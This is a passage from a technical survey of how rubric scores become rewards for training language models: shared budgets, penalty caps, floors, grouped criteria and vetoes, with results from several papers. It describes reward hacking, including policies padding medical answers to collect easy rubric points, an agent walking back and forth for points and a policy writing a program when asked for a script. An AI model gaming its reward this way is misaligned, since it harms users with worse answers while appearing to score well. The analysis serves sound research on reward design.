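The budgets for good features and faults must add up to less than the accuracy reward, so that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Keeping each budget below the accuracy reward isn't enough. If the accuracy reward is 1 and each budget is 0.6, a correct answer with the full penalty gets 0.4, while a wrong answer with the full bonus gets 0.6.

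GRPO preserves this order, since it subtracts the same mean from every reward in a group and divides by the same positive number. But it can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a group contains the worst correct answer (0.6), the best wrong one (0.3) and two wrong answers with every pitfall (−0.4 each). The mean is 0.025, and the advantages are about +1.31, +0.63, −0.97 and −0.97, so the best wrong answer becomes more likely. Under a plain accuracy reward, all three wrong answers would have had an advantage of −0.58.

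The condition also compares single answers, whereas training raises the average reward. Suppose the policy has two answer styles. Short answers are correct 80% of the time and trigger no criteria, so they average 0.8. Long answers are correct 60% of the time but always earn all three bonuses, so they average 0.9. Training will favour the long answers even though every correct answer outranks every wrong one. In the extreme case, bonuses and avoided penalties under these budgets could make up for a loss of almost 70 percentage points in accuracy.

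Another way to keep correct answers above wrong ones is to give bonuses only to correct answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a model to judge which of two answers is better. A wrong judgement in the required format receives 0, and a correct one receives between 1 and 1 + λ, depending on how well its reasoning matches a list of key points. Correct judgements therefore score higher for any λ. With λ = 0.3, the long answers in the example would average 0.78, slightly less than the short ones, but they would again average more if they were correct 65% of the time. Accordingly, *EnGRICH* does not claim that the highest average reward means the highest accuracy. One drawback of the rule is that a group of wrong judgements in the right format produces no update, because they all receive 0.

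### How a long list weakens each penalty

A fixed budget is divided among the pitfalls, so each new pitfall reduces the penalty for the existing ones. Suppose one of the three bonuses in the overdose rubric rewards explaining what happens after the dose, and the policy's usual explanation includes the false claim that the person can safely stay alone. With four pitfalls, the bonus adds 0.1 and the fault subtracts 0.1, so the policy gains nothing by including the explanation. With eight pitfalls, the fault subtracts only 0.05, so including the same explanation increases the total reward by 0.05.

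The table compares this with a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each pitfall. In every row, accuracy is worth 1, the bonuses share a budget of 0.3, and the best wrong answer gets 0.3.

| Number of pitfalls | Cost of one fault, shared budget of 0.4 | Net gain from a 0.1 bonus that triggers one fault | Worst correct answer, shared budget | Worst correct answer, fixed price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
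| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.03 | +0.07 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

A fixed penalty for each fault stays the same however many pitfalls are listed, but once there are seven, a correct answer can rank below a wrong one. A shared budget prevents this, but the penalty for each fault shrinks as the list grows. Which problem is worse depends on the policy. Answers rarely commit all seven faults, so fixed penalties will seldom rank a correct answer below a wrong one. The smaller penalty under a shared budget affects every answer that commits even one fault.

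Earning a bonus while triggering one pitfall raises the total reward whenever B₊/N₊ is larger than B₋/N₋. With eight pitfalls and the bonuses unchanged, the pitfall budget would have to exceed 0.8 to prevent this. Adding the 0.3 for bonuses would bring the total above 1.1, which breaks the ordering condition, so the designer also has to shrink the bonuses. For example, budgets of 0.24 for bonuses and 0.72 for pitfalls add up to 0.96, and make each bonus add 0.08 and each pitfall subtract 0.09.

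An answer may gain several bonuses through a single pitfall, so a cautious designer would make the penalty for one pitfall larger than all the bonuses combined. With eight pitfalls, a bonus budget of 0.1 and a pitfall budget of 0.88 achieve this, since each pitfall then carries a penalty of 0.11. These budgets also keep every correct answer above every wrong one, but only narrowly, since the worst correct answer gets 0.12 and the best wrong one gets 0.10.

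*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in one of its comparison runs, which raises the weights of absence-based criteria (those that an answer meets by being free of something). A violation should lower the reward by at least as much as the answer could gain by meeting more presence-based criteria, which reward included content. Some such correction is needed because absence-based criteria are rare in the training data. In RubricHub, the widely used collection of rubrics that the paper trains on, they make up 8.6% of the criteria, while 90.2% are presence-based. If all the criteria share one total, the absence-based ones carry little weight. Ryu and colleagues found that training on ordinary rubric coverage made policies meet fewer absence-based criteria than before. A separate budget would guarantee these criteria a share of the reward, which is the opposite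 of the dilution problem and the best argument for dividing the reward by category.

### Fixed prices with a ceiling

Many rubrics, including those of HealthBench and of Gunjal and colleagues, give each criterion a fixed weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that an answer can then make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Dividing a category's budget equally among its criteria has the same weakness within that category.

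It is possible to keep fixed prices and still limit the total, by cutting off the sum of the penalties. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, do this in training a model to write interactive web applications. The policy, Ling-3.0-Flash, has 124 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token, so it is larger than most models in this field. A judge reads the generated code without running it. Code in the wrong format or with serious errors in the source earns 0, and code that would fail when it runs earns 0.1. Any other application starts at 1 and loses points for each requirement that it violates:

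reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

P is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. The penalty for each violation depends on the type of requirement and how serious the violation is.

| Requirement | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| A rule that the application must follow | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A visible effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

An application that lacks one core feature and makes one major rule error has P = 0.47 and receives a reward of 0.624. These two faults would lower the reward by the same amount whether the list had five requirements or fifty, which is why Jin and colleagues chose not to divide by the length of the list. One disadvantage, they acknowledge, is that a single defect can lose points twice when two requirements overlap in meaning.

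The ceiling keeps P below 1, so an application that runs always earns more than 0.2 and therefore more than one that does not run, as the ordering condition requires. But once the penalties reach the ceiling, further faults do not lower the reward. The penalties for three missing core features add up to 1.05, which is over the ceiling, so an application that lacks three gets the same reward as one that lacks ten. A policy that learns to supply two of five missing core features also gets no increase in reward, because the penalties for the other three are still over the ceiling. If all eight applications in a group are over the ceiling, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update.

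It is unclear how often this happened. Jin and colleagues selected 3,626 training tasks from a pool of 55,000, partly because the model's attempts at them received different rewards. This would have removed many of the tasks on which every attempt exceeded the ceiling.

One of their runs used something close to an accuracy reward, giving an application 1 if it met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications, was 26.85% before reinforcement learning and 27.00% after this run. With the graded reward, it rose to 33.00%. The strict reward probably helped less because few applications met every requirement, so most groups contained only zeros. The graded reward differs from the strict one in several ways at once, including the points for partial success, the unequal point values and the ceiling. No run removed the ceiling or replaced the fixed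 point values with a shared budget.

### A 15-point base with a capped penalty

A reward for questions about heart disease combines a shared penalty budget with a prize for perfection. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, compute it as follows:

reward = max(0, 15s − 4.5ρ) + 5 if the answer is flawless

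Here s is the share of the rubric's positive points that the answer earned, and ρ is the share of its negative points that the answer incurred. A flawless answer meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one. The total runs from 0 to 20. An answer with 80% of the positive points and half of the negative ones gets 12 − 2.25 = 9.75. (The formula also raises negative results to zero, a step with consequences of its own.)

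Ahmadi and colleagues capped penalties at 30% of the base so that unsafe answers would lose noticeably while most partly correct ones would stay above zero. An answer with every positive point and every listed fault therefore gets 10.5, the same as a faultless answer with 70% of the positive points. This is lenient for a medical assistant, at least if any of the faults are dangerous.

The 5-point prize partly makes up for this. With ten equally weighted pitfalls, each fault lowers the reward by 0.45. The first fault in an otherwise flawless answer also loses the prize, so it lowers the reward by 5.45, and a second fault lowers it by another 0.45. An answer that misses even one positive criterion can't win the prize, so its first fault lowers the reward by only 0.45. The strong incentive to avoid faults therefore applies only when an answer meets every positive criterion.

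The training questions came from the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, which has only about one pitfall per question. A lone pitfall receives the whole 4.5 points whether the rubric writer gave it −1 or −2, because its share ρ is 1 in both cases. The share formula therefore reflects a pitfall's severity only relative to other pitfalls on the same question.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested a second formula, in which the penalties can take away half of the normalised score instead of 30%. It multiplies the result by a factor that grows with the number of criteria, from about 1.11 for five criteria to 1.2 for twenty-five. They wanted the model to learn more from prompts with long rubrics. Under GRPO, however, this factor can have hardly any effect on what the policy learns, because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt and the advantage formula cancels it.

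Each reward was used to train a version of Qwen3-14B, with a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judging each criterion. On 500 heart-related HealthBench questions, accuracy was 0.362 for the original model, 0.498 after training with the first reward and 0.502 with the second. Training with two rewards modelled on those of Gunjal and colleagues gave 0.396 with separate verdicts and 0.412 with an overall mark, and the differences were statistically significant. Some of the gain over the original model may come from a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

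These results provide little evidence about the penalty's effect, because none of the runs removed it or changed only its size, and the two new rewards, with caps of 30% and 50%, scored almost the same. Some penalties may also have had the wrong sign, as in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example of their data format, the criterion "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" carries −2.

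A physician also reviewed 56 answers from the model trained with the second reward. One was unsafe outright, and eight could have caused serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further advice. Five answers missed an emergency referral, and four gave false reassurance. The physician did not review answers from a model trained without the penalty, so the review does not show whether a heavier penalty would have removed these faults.

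### Budgets for agents that act in many steps

So far, each reward has applied once, to a finished answer. An agent that searches the web or shops online takes many actions, and a reward can score each of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, give every step a budget for each of three categories:

- Evidence criteria add reward when an action reveals information relevant to the task, such as where an object is.
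- Execution criteria add reward when an action completes something the task requires, such as picking the object up.
- Invalidity criteria subtract reward when an action is malformed, unavailable, rejected by the environment or a useless repetition.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use comparable categories called Suggest, Pitfall and Bonus for steps of reasoning.

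Single steps are scored because an untrained agent rarely succeeds. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 96.5% of early rollouts failed. In 85.6% of groups every rollout failed, so a reward for success alone gave GRPO nothing to compare in those groups. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts were useful, at least in the sense that the environment accepted them.

Each category has five criteria. A language model wrote them once for each benchmark, as conditions that a program can check against what the environment returns. A second program fills in task details, such as which object the agent has to find. No language model judges the actions during training, which avoids the unreliable verdicts found in other rubric rewards. A badly written condition would still give the policy the wrong training signal.

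*TRCA* turns the verdicts into two rewards. The first, which it calls the foundational reward, applies the budget rule at every step. A triggered criterion adds or subtracts its category's budget divided by the number of criteria in the category. The second, the breakthrough reward, uses the same shares but pays only for Evidence and Execution criteria that the agent has not met earlier in the episode. The final reward for a step is a mixture:

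step reward = (1 − λ) × foundational + λ × breakthrough

The experiments use λ = 0.8. The paper gives the budgets only as symbols, so the following table uses an assumed budget of 0.5 for each category, which makes every criterion worth 0.1. The four steps come from the paper's example about finding an apple.

| Step | Foundational | Breakthrough | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks in a container and sees the apple | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
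| It takes the apple | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| It repeats the observation that showed where the apple was | +0.1 | 0 | +0.02 |
| It issues a malformed command | −0.1 | 0 | −0.02 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that these rewards are bounded. Let B₊ be the sum of the Evidence and Execution budgets and B₋ the Invalidity budget. At any step, the foundational reward lies between −B₋ and B₊, the breakthrough reward between 0 and B₊, and the mixture between −(1 − λ)B₋ and B₊. As with a single answer, the bounds hold because the number of criteria triggered in a category cannot exceed the number it contains.

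Even with a limit on each step, the total reward can grow with the length of the episode. Over 25 steps, the maximum length in the ALFWorld experiments, the foundational reward could in principle reach 25 × B₊. Klassen's agent, which walked back and forth for points, exploited a reward of this kind. The breakthrough reward avoids this problem by making the reward for each step equal to the increase in Φ, the value of all the positive criteria met so far. These rewards add up to the final value of Φ, which can never exceed B₊, however long the episode lasts, because each criterion counts once.

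The construction resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, but it lacks their guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Their method cancels the potential at the end of an episode, whereas here the agent keeps it. An agent that has met more criteria therefore ends with a higher total, which can change which policy is best. This is intentional, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the guarantee.

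The mixture also retains part of the original problem, because the proven limit on the episode total applies only to the breakthrough part. At λ = 0.8, a fifth of the foundational reward remains and can still accumulate. Over 25 steps, the upper limit is 0.2 × 25 × B₊ + 0.8 × B₊ = 5.8 × B₊. *TRCA* discounts later rewards by 5% per step, which lowers the limit to about 3.7 × B₊. Real episodes will stay well below this, since an agent cannot meet every criterion at every step and the Invalidity category covers useless repetition.

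For the same reason, it is hard to check here the condition that ensured correct answers were rewarded more than wrong ones. Success in the task is worth 1. With the illustrative budgets, B₊ would also be 1, and a long failed episode could in theory collect more reward than a short successful one. *TRCA* reduces this risk by adding two advantages. One compares whole rollouts by success alone. The other compares actions that different rollouts took in similar situations, using the task reward and the step rewards that followed. If every rollout in a group fails, the first advantage is zero and the step rewards alone determine the update.

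*TRCA* treats faults differently from achievements. It leaves Invalidity out of the breakthrough reward and penalises it at every step, because counting each fault only once would leave later repetitions unpenalised, as the ceiling on penalties for web applications does. The mixture therefore penalises faults at only a fifth of their stated budget, while a newly met positive criterion earns its full share from the two parts together. If the budgets are equal, one new piece of evidence offsets five faults.

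### What TRCA achieved, and the missing test of its penalty

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the method on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and questions that require searching. They averaged the ALFWorld and WebShop results over three training runs. GRPO with a reward only for success corresponds to training on accuracy alone. GiGPO also rewards only success but, like *TRCA*, compares individual actions taken in similar situations. GraphGPO scores actions by how they relate to successful endings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed or search questions answered correctly.

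| Task | Policy size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 83.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 71.4 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 75.0 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Search, average of seven datasets | 3 billion | – | 42.1 | – | 45.4 |
| Search, average of seven datasets | 7 billion | – | 47.2 | – | 48.4 |

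*TRCA* beats GRPO by 7 to 14 points on the first two benchmarks. Part of that lead comes from comparing individual actions, which GRPO does not do. GiGPO is a better baseline for judging the step rewards, and *TRCA* beats it by 4 to 5 points on ALFWorld and 11 to 13 on WebShop. *TRCA* leads GraphGPO on ALFWorld by 0.3 and 1.2 points, but the standard deviations between its own runs are 2.7 and 1.4, so the two methods may be equally good. On the search questions, the best earlier method, HCAPO, averaged 43.5 and 47.3, and *TRCA* beats it by about 2 points with the smaller model and 1 with the larger.

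The method also learned faster than GRPO. On ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, the smallest policy reached 69.2% success after 3,840 rollouts, compared with 46.7% after 6,400 rollouts for GRPO. This fits the purpose of the step rewards, which is to give the agent something to learn from before it succeeds.

The ablations don't isolate the effect of the Invalidity penalty, because each removes either the foundational or the breakthrough reward as a whole. Both removals lowered performance on all three kinds of task. Removing the breakthrough reward did more harm, even though that run penalised faults at their full budget instead of a fifth of it. That run also restored full reward for repeated achievements, so the effect of the heavier penalty can't be separated from the effect of that change.

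Varying λ gives a second indirect test. On ALFWorld, success fell from 92.0% at λ = 0.8 to 88.3% at λ = 1, where only the breakthrough reward remains and faults are not penalised. But this setting also removes the reward for useful actions that meet a criterion again. The 3.7-point drop could come from removing the penalty, this reward or both, and with a standard deviation of 2.7, some of it may be chance. A proper test would set the Invalidity budget to zero and leave everything else unchanged.

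That test may show only a small effect. The prompts for ALFWorld and WebShop list the available actions, and the ALFWorld prompt tells the agent to copy one word for word, which should make invalid actions rare. An invalid action also wastes one of a limited number of steps, so the reward for success already partly discourages it. In the paper's three sample episodes, all successful, no action triggered an Invalidity criterion. The penalty probably matters most early in training, when the agent still takes many invalid actions, and comparing their number per episode with and without the penalty would show this better than comparing final success rates.

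## Combining the verdicts: sums, floors and vetoes

An aggregation rule turns the judge's verdicts into a single reward. Most projects use a weighted sum. Some also apply a floor, which raises negative totals to zero. Others use a veto, which lets one fault cancel credit earned on other criteria. The choice can greatly affect how the trained model behaves. In one careful comparison, training on a plain sum made a model's medical answers much less appropriate, and grouping the same criteria differently reversed about a third of that decline.

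### Two ways to add up a signed rubric

Suppose a rubric's bonus criteria are worth P points in total and its pitfall criteria N points. An answer earns E bonus points and incurs F penalty points. HealthBench's formula, here called (a), is

a = (E − F) / P

Many projects then clip the result to between 0 and 1. The reversed version, (b), gives credit for avoided faults instead:

b = (E + N − F) / (P + N)

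Since E − F equals P × a, this is the same as

b = (P × a + N) / (P + N)

P and N are the same for every answer to a prompt, so form (b) multiplies every unclipped score by P/(P + N) and adds N/(P + N). GRPO's advantage formula cancels both changes.

The table shows four answers to a prompt with P = 10 and N = 8.

| Net points (E − F) | (a) unclipped | (a) clipped | (b) | Advantage from (b) or unclipped (a) | Advantage from clipped (a) |
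|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 | +1.39 | +1.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.49 | −0.30 |
| −6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.76 | −0.70 |
| −8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.12 | −0.70 |

For the same reason, the choice of denominator makes no difference. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics, but GRPO cancels that division too.

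Dr. GRPO lacks this scaling, so form (b) shrinks its updates by the factor P/(P + N), here 10/18, and prompts with heavy penalties count for less. The choice also matters when the rubric score is only one part of the reward. The four unclipped scores span 1.4 under (a) and 0.78 under (b), so an added accuracy reward of 1 has nearly twice as much relative weight under (b).

### What a floor hides

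Clipping gives the two worst answers the same score, although one is 2 points worse than the other. A policy therefore gets no extra reward for removing a 2-point fault from the worst answer.

The floor also changes the advantages of answers that stay above it. In the example, it raises the group mean from −0.175 to 0.175, so the answer with 1 net point now falls below the mean. That answer's advantage drops from +0.49 to −0.30, and GRPO makes it less likely instead of more likely.

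If all four answers had negative totals, they would all receive 0 and GRPO would make no update. The policy would then learn nothing from the prompts where it makes the most serious mistakes. In the haemophilia example from HealthBench, mentioning fluids raised the answer's score from −0.4 to −0.12, but the floor turns both scores into 0. A designer who wants rewards between 0 and 1 can use form (b), which never falls below zero and so needs no floor.

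How often the floor applies depends on the size of the penalties. In Ahmadi and colleagues' reward for questions about heart disease, an answer with every listed fault reaches the floor only if it earns less than 30% of the positive points. With heavier penalties, like those in the table, the floor applies much sooner.

### How easy points make up for a serious fault

Both formulas are sums, so easy bonuses can offset a serious fault. Suppose the ten bonus points come from ten one-point items, and the most dangerous fault deducts 4 points. An answer with this fault and eight of the items scores 4. A safe answer with three items scores 3, so GRPO favours the dangerous one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this effect compensation.

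It also explains why a policy is likely to learn such answers. In a sum, the reward for meeting a criterion does not depend on how hard it is to meet. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care may add as much to the reward as reminding them to drink water. The policy can add the reminder to almost any answer, but the judgement takes clinical reasoning that it often gets wrong, so adding reminders is the easier way to raise the average reward. This argument is about which answers the reward favours and does not prove that training will produce them, so it needs a test.

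If the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, equally weighted criteria may still influence the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly separate met from unmet criteria but by different amounts. For example, if it scores one criterion 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and another 0.6 and 0.5, meeting the first raises the reward eight times as much. Converting each score to yes or no removes this imbalance but produces many ties.

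### A policy that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the effect of compensation on medical answers. The main policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained for 300 steps on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with formula (a) as the reward. These rubrics have about 30 criteria each, all positive, so the floor had no effect. The experiment shows how bonuses that are easy to earn make up for missing advice. Bonuses can also offset a penalty in a sum, but the experiment did not test this.

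The study scored the trained policy on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the weighted share of each question's own criteria that the answer meets, which is close to what the reward measured. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and the results are averages over three training runs.

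Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller policy's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

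The size of the fall depends on the judge. The score fell from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same model family as the one used in training, and from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also favoured the untrained model when they compared pairs of medical answers without seeing any rubric, preferring it in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided, respectively.

An answer-editing test showed that the reward favoured such answers before any training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion required raised it by 22.7. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase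 changed the reward by 1.1 points, so differences of that size may be noise. An answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more relevant item therefore scores higher than the original.

The damage varied between subjects. Appropriateness, measured on four shared criteria such as whether an answer deals with the main request first, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, naming an item earned almost no reward because the criteria require steps such as deriving a particular energy. Science answers still became less focused, because adding correct but unrequested material increased the reward. The study found no explanation for the improvement in writing.

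### Length, weights and staying close to the original model

The study also tested whether anything other than the sum could explain the fall. The KL penalty in the table discourages movement away from the original model, and a higher number means a stronger penalty.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
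| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the fall. Length may still contribute, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

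The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness did not improve. Giving critical criteria more weight does not help if the policy can still gain more reward by adding easy material. The experiment is a weak test of the penalty, though, because ordinary criteria in an example rubric from the paper are worth 7 to 10 points. If that is typical, a 1-point penalty is far too small to deter needless tests.

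With a KL penalty of 0.01, coverage fell but appropriateness hardly changed. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3 because, according to the study, the policy had almost stopped learning. Coverage was still 1.8 points above the untrained model's, so the policy had learned a little.

The training data do not seem to be the cause either. RubricHub also supplies sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. A model trained to imitate these answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, both well above the untrained model's scores.

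### Groups of criteria that must hold together

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it, so the reward is

reward = weight of the complete groups / total weight

Before training, a language model forms the groups and rewrites each one as a short paragraph. The judge gives one verdict per paragraph. A pitfall inside a group becomes a requirement to avoid the fault. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

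One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are worth 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

- recognising the emergency (59 points)
- explaining the possible causes (118)
- describing the tests to expect (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

The first group fails if the answer presents the situation as not urgent. An answer that misses a 10-point criterion in that group loses 4% of the reward under a sum, but under ProRubric it loses the whole group, or 25%.

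Grouping also reduces the value of isolated easy points. If the criteria in a group are independent, the gain from meeting one of them more often is proportional to the probability that the answer meets all the others. When that probability is 10%, meeting an easy criterion adds a tenth of the group's weight to the expected reward, compared with the full weight when the answer already meets all the others.

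The next table compares ways of combining the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Aggregation rule | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
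| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The second row gives the clearest evidence that the sum itself does harm, because only the grouping changed and appropriateness rose by 8.9 points. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as strict groups, and so did a single overall mark for the original list, which needs no grouping. All three avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. With the larger policy, the overall mark reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the plain sum 29.5. In science, where the criteria require more substance, the overall mark and grouping the criteria in their original wording both helped much less than ProRubric.

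The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. They did change the incentive in the answer-editing test, where adding a needless high-risk test to an answer now lowered its score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, perhaps because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had little credit to remove.

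ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric adds the group scores together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, the best compromise among the reinforcement learning runs for someone who wants to lose little appropriateness. Training the model to imitate the sample answers gave higher scores on both measures, but lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%. ProRubric left MedQA accuracy almost unchanged at 65.1%, while the plain sum lowered it to 62.6%. The study did not train a policy on an accuracy reward.

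Adding one criterion to every rubric was simpler than the grouping and helped almost as much. The criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with a plain sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' test criteria, so the study does not count it as part of the method. The result still suggests that both the missing criterion and the sum contributed to the damage.

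### Letting one fault cancel the reward

A veto goes further than a failure clause because it cancels the credit for the whole answer. A large penalty combined with a floor has the same effect. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, subtracts 1 for each mandatory requirement that an answer fails and raises negative results to zero. Since the rest of the score lies between 0 and 1, a single failure brings the total to zero.

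Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics contain positive criteria, for example that the answer reads a chart value correctly, and pitfalls that describe common mistakes or objects that are not in the image. Without a pitfall, the reward is

reward = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × weighted share of positive criteria met

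If the judge confirms even one pitfall, the answer loses both parts of its reward. A small reward for correct formatting is separate. The rubric writer gives each pitfall a weight of −1 or −2, but the veto is the same for either weight.

In a group of four answers, one is correct and meets all the positive criteria, two are correct and meet 60% of them, and one is wrong but meets 40%. If none has a vetoed fault, their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If the judge finds a pitfall in one of the 0.8 answers, its reward falls to 0 and its advantage becomes −1.21, compared with −0.73 for the wrong answer. The veto therefore ranks a correct answer with a fault below a wrong answer without one, which category budgets can be set to prevent. This ranking makes sense for the overdose answer with the dangerous advice, but it seems too harsh for a harmless slip in a description of a picture.

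Tian and colleagues compared their rubric rewards with an accuracy reward, using an 8-billion-parameter model and the same 50,248 training examples. With the accuracy reward alone, the model averaged 66.25 on four tests of general and academic knowledge. It averaged 67.74 with the rubric added, and 68.04 when they also standardised each criterion separately and gave its credit only to the relevant part of the answer. On seven measures of visual mathematics, charts and logic, this last version scored 62.45, compared with 61.94 for the accuracy reward alone.

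These ablations do not test the veto, because no run removed it while keeping the positive criteria. The runs with and without rubrics also used different batch sizes. The gains might come entirely from the positive criteria, and the veto might have helped or hurt.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) veto answers for missing essentials instead of for listed faults. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise it receives the weighted sum, so extra details can raise the reward only when the answer largely meets the essential criteria. They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model with this reward on each of three datasets and compared it with one trained on an accuracy reward. The average over 15 benchmarks was higher with the rubric reward each time, at 77.7 against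 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4 and 78.2 against 77.4. They too did not train a version without the veto.

### Evidence for strict rules

One direct comparison favours a veto. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that exploit a rubric during training and writes new constraints against them. In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote a Python program. The new constraint required a broadcast script, and breaking it reduced the whole reward to zero.

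With a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared this veto with averaging the same kind of constraints in with the other criteria. The veto scored 5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, which tests instruction following. Ordinary rubrics without the new constraints scored 2.0 and 81.2. With an average, a policy can break one constraint and make up the lost score on other criteria. The veto prevents this, which is especially useful when the constraint exists to stop a known trick.

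*AdvancedIF* (2025) supports an even stricter rule, which gives a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Before training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion in 51.4% of the test conversations. This rose to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% with a reward for the share of criteria met, and 55.7% with an equal mixture of the two. The test also counts only perfect answers, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

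The averages also don't show how much the results varied by type of instruction. On complex single requests, the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 66.4%, while the one trained with the share-based reward scored 49.8%, worse than before training. But on instructions carried over from earlier turns, the share-based reward led to the higher score, 64.4% against 56.4%. These results make it hard to conclude that stricter rewards are better in general, even for following instructions.

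A veto can also exclude groups of answers from training without being part of the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses a separate, token-by-token reward and rejects groups in which too many answers fail the rubric. On two tasks, revising paragraphs and answering medical questions, this worked better than adding the same verdicts to the reward. In the paragraph task, the policy trained on the combined reward stopped revising the text. Its confident but empty answers still received enough of the token-by-token reward to influence training.

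### The cost of a mistaken verdict

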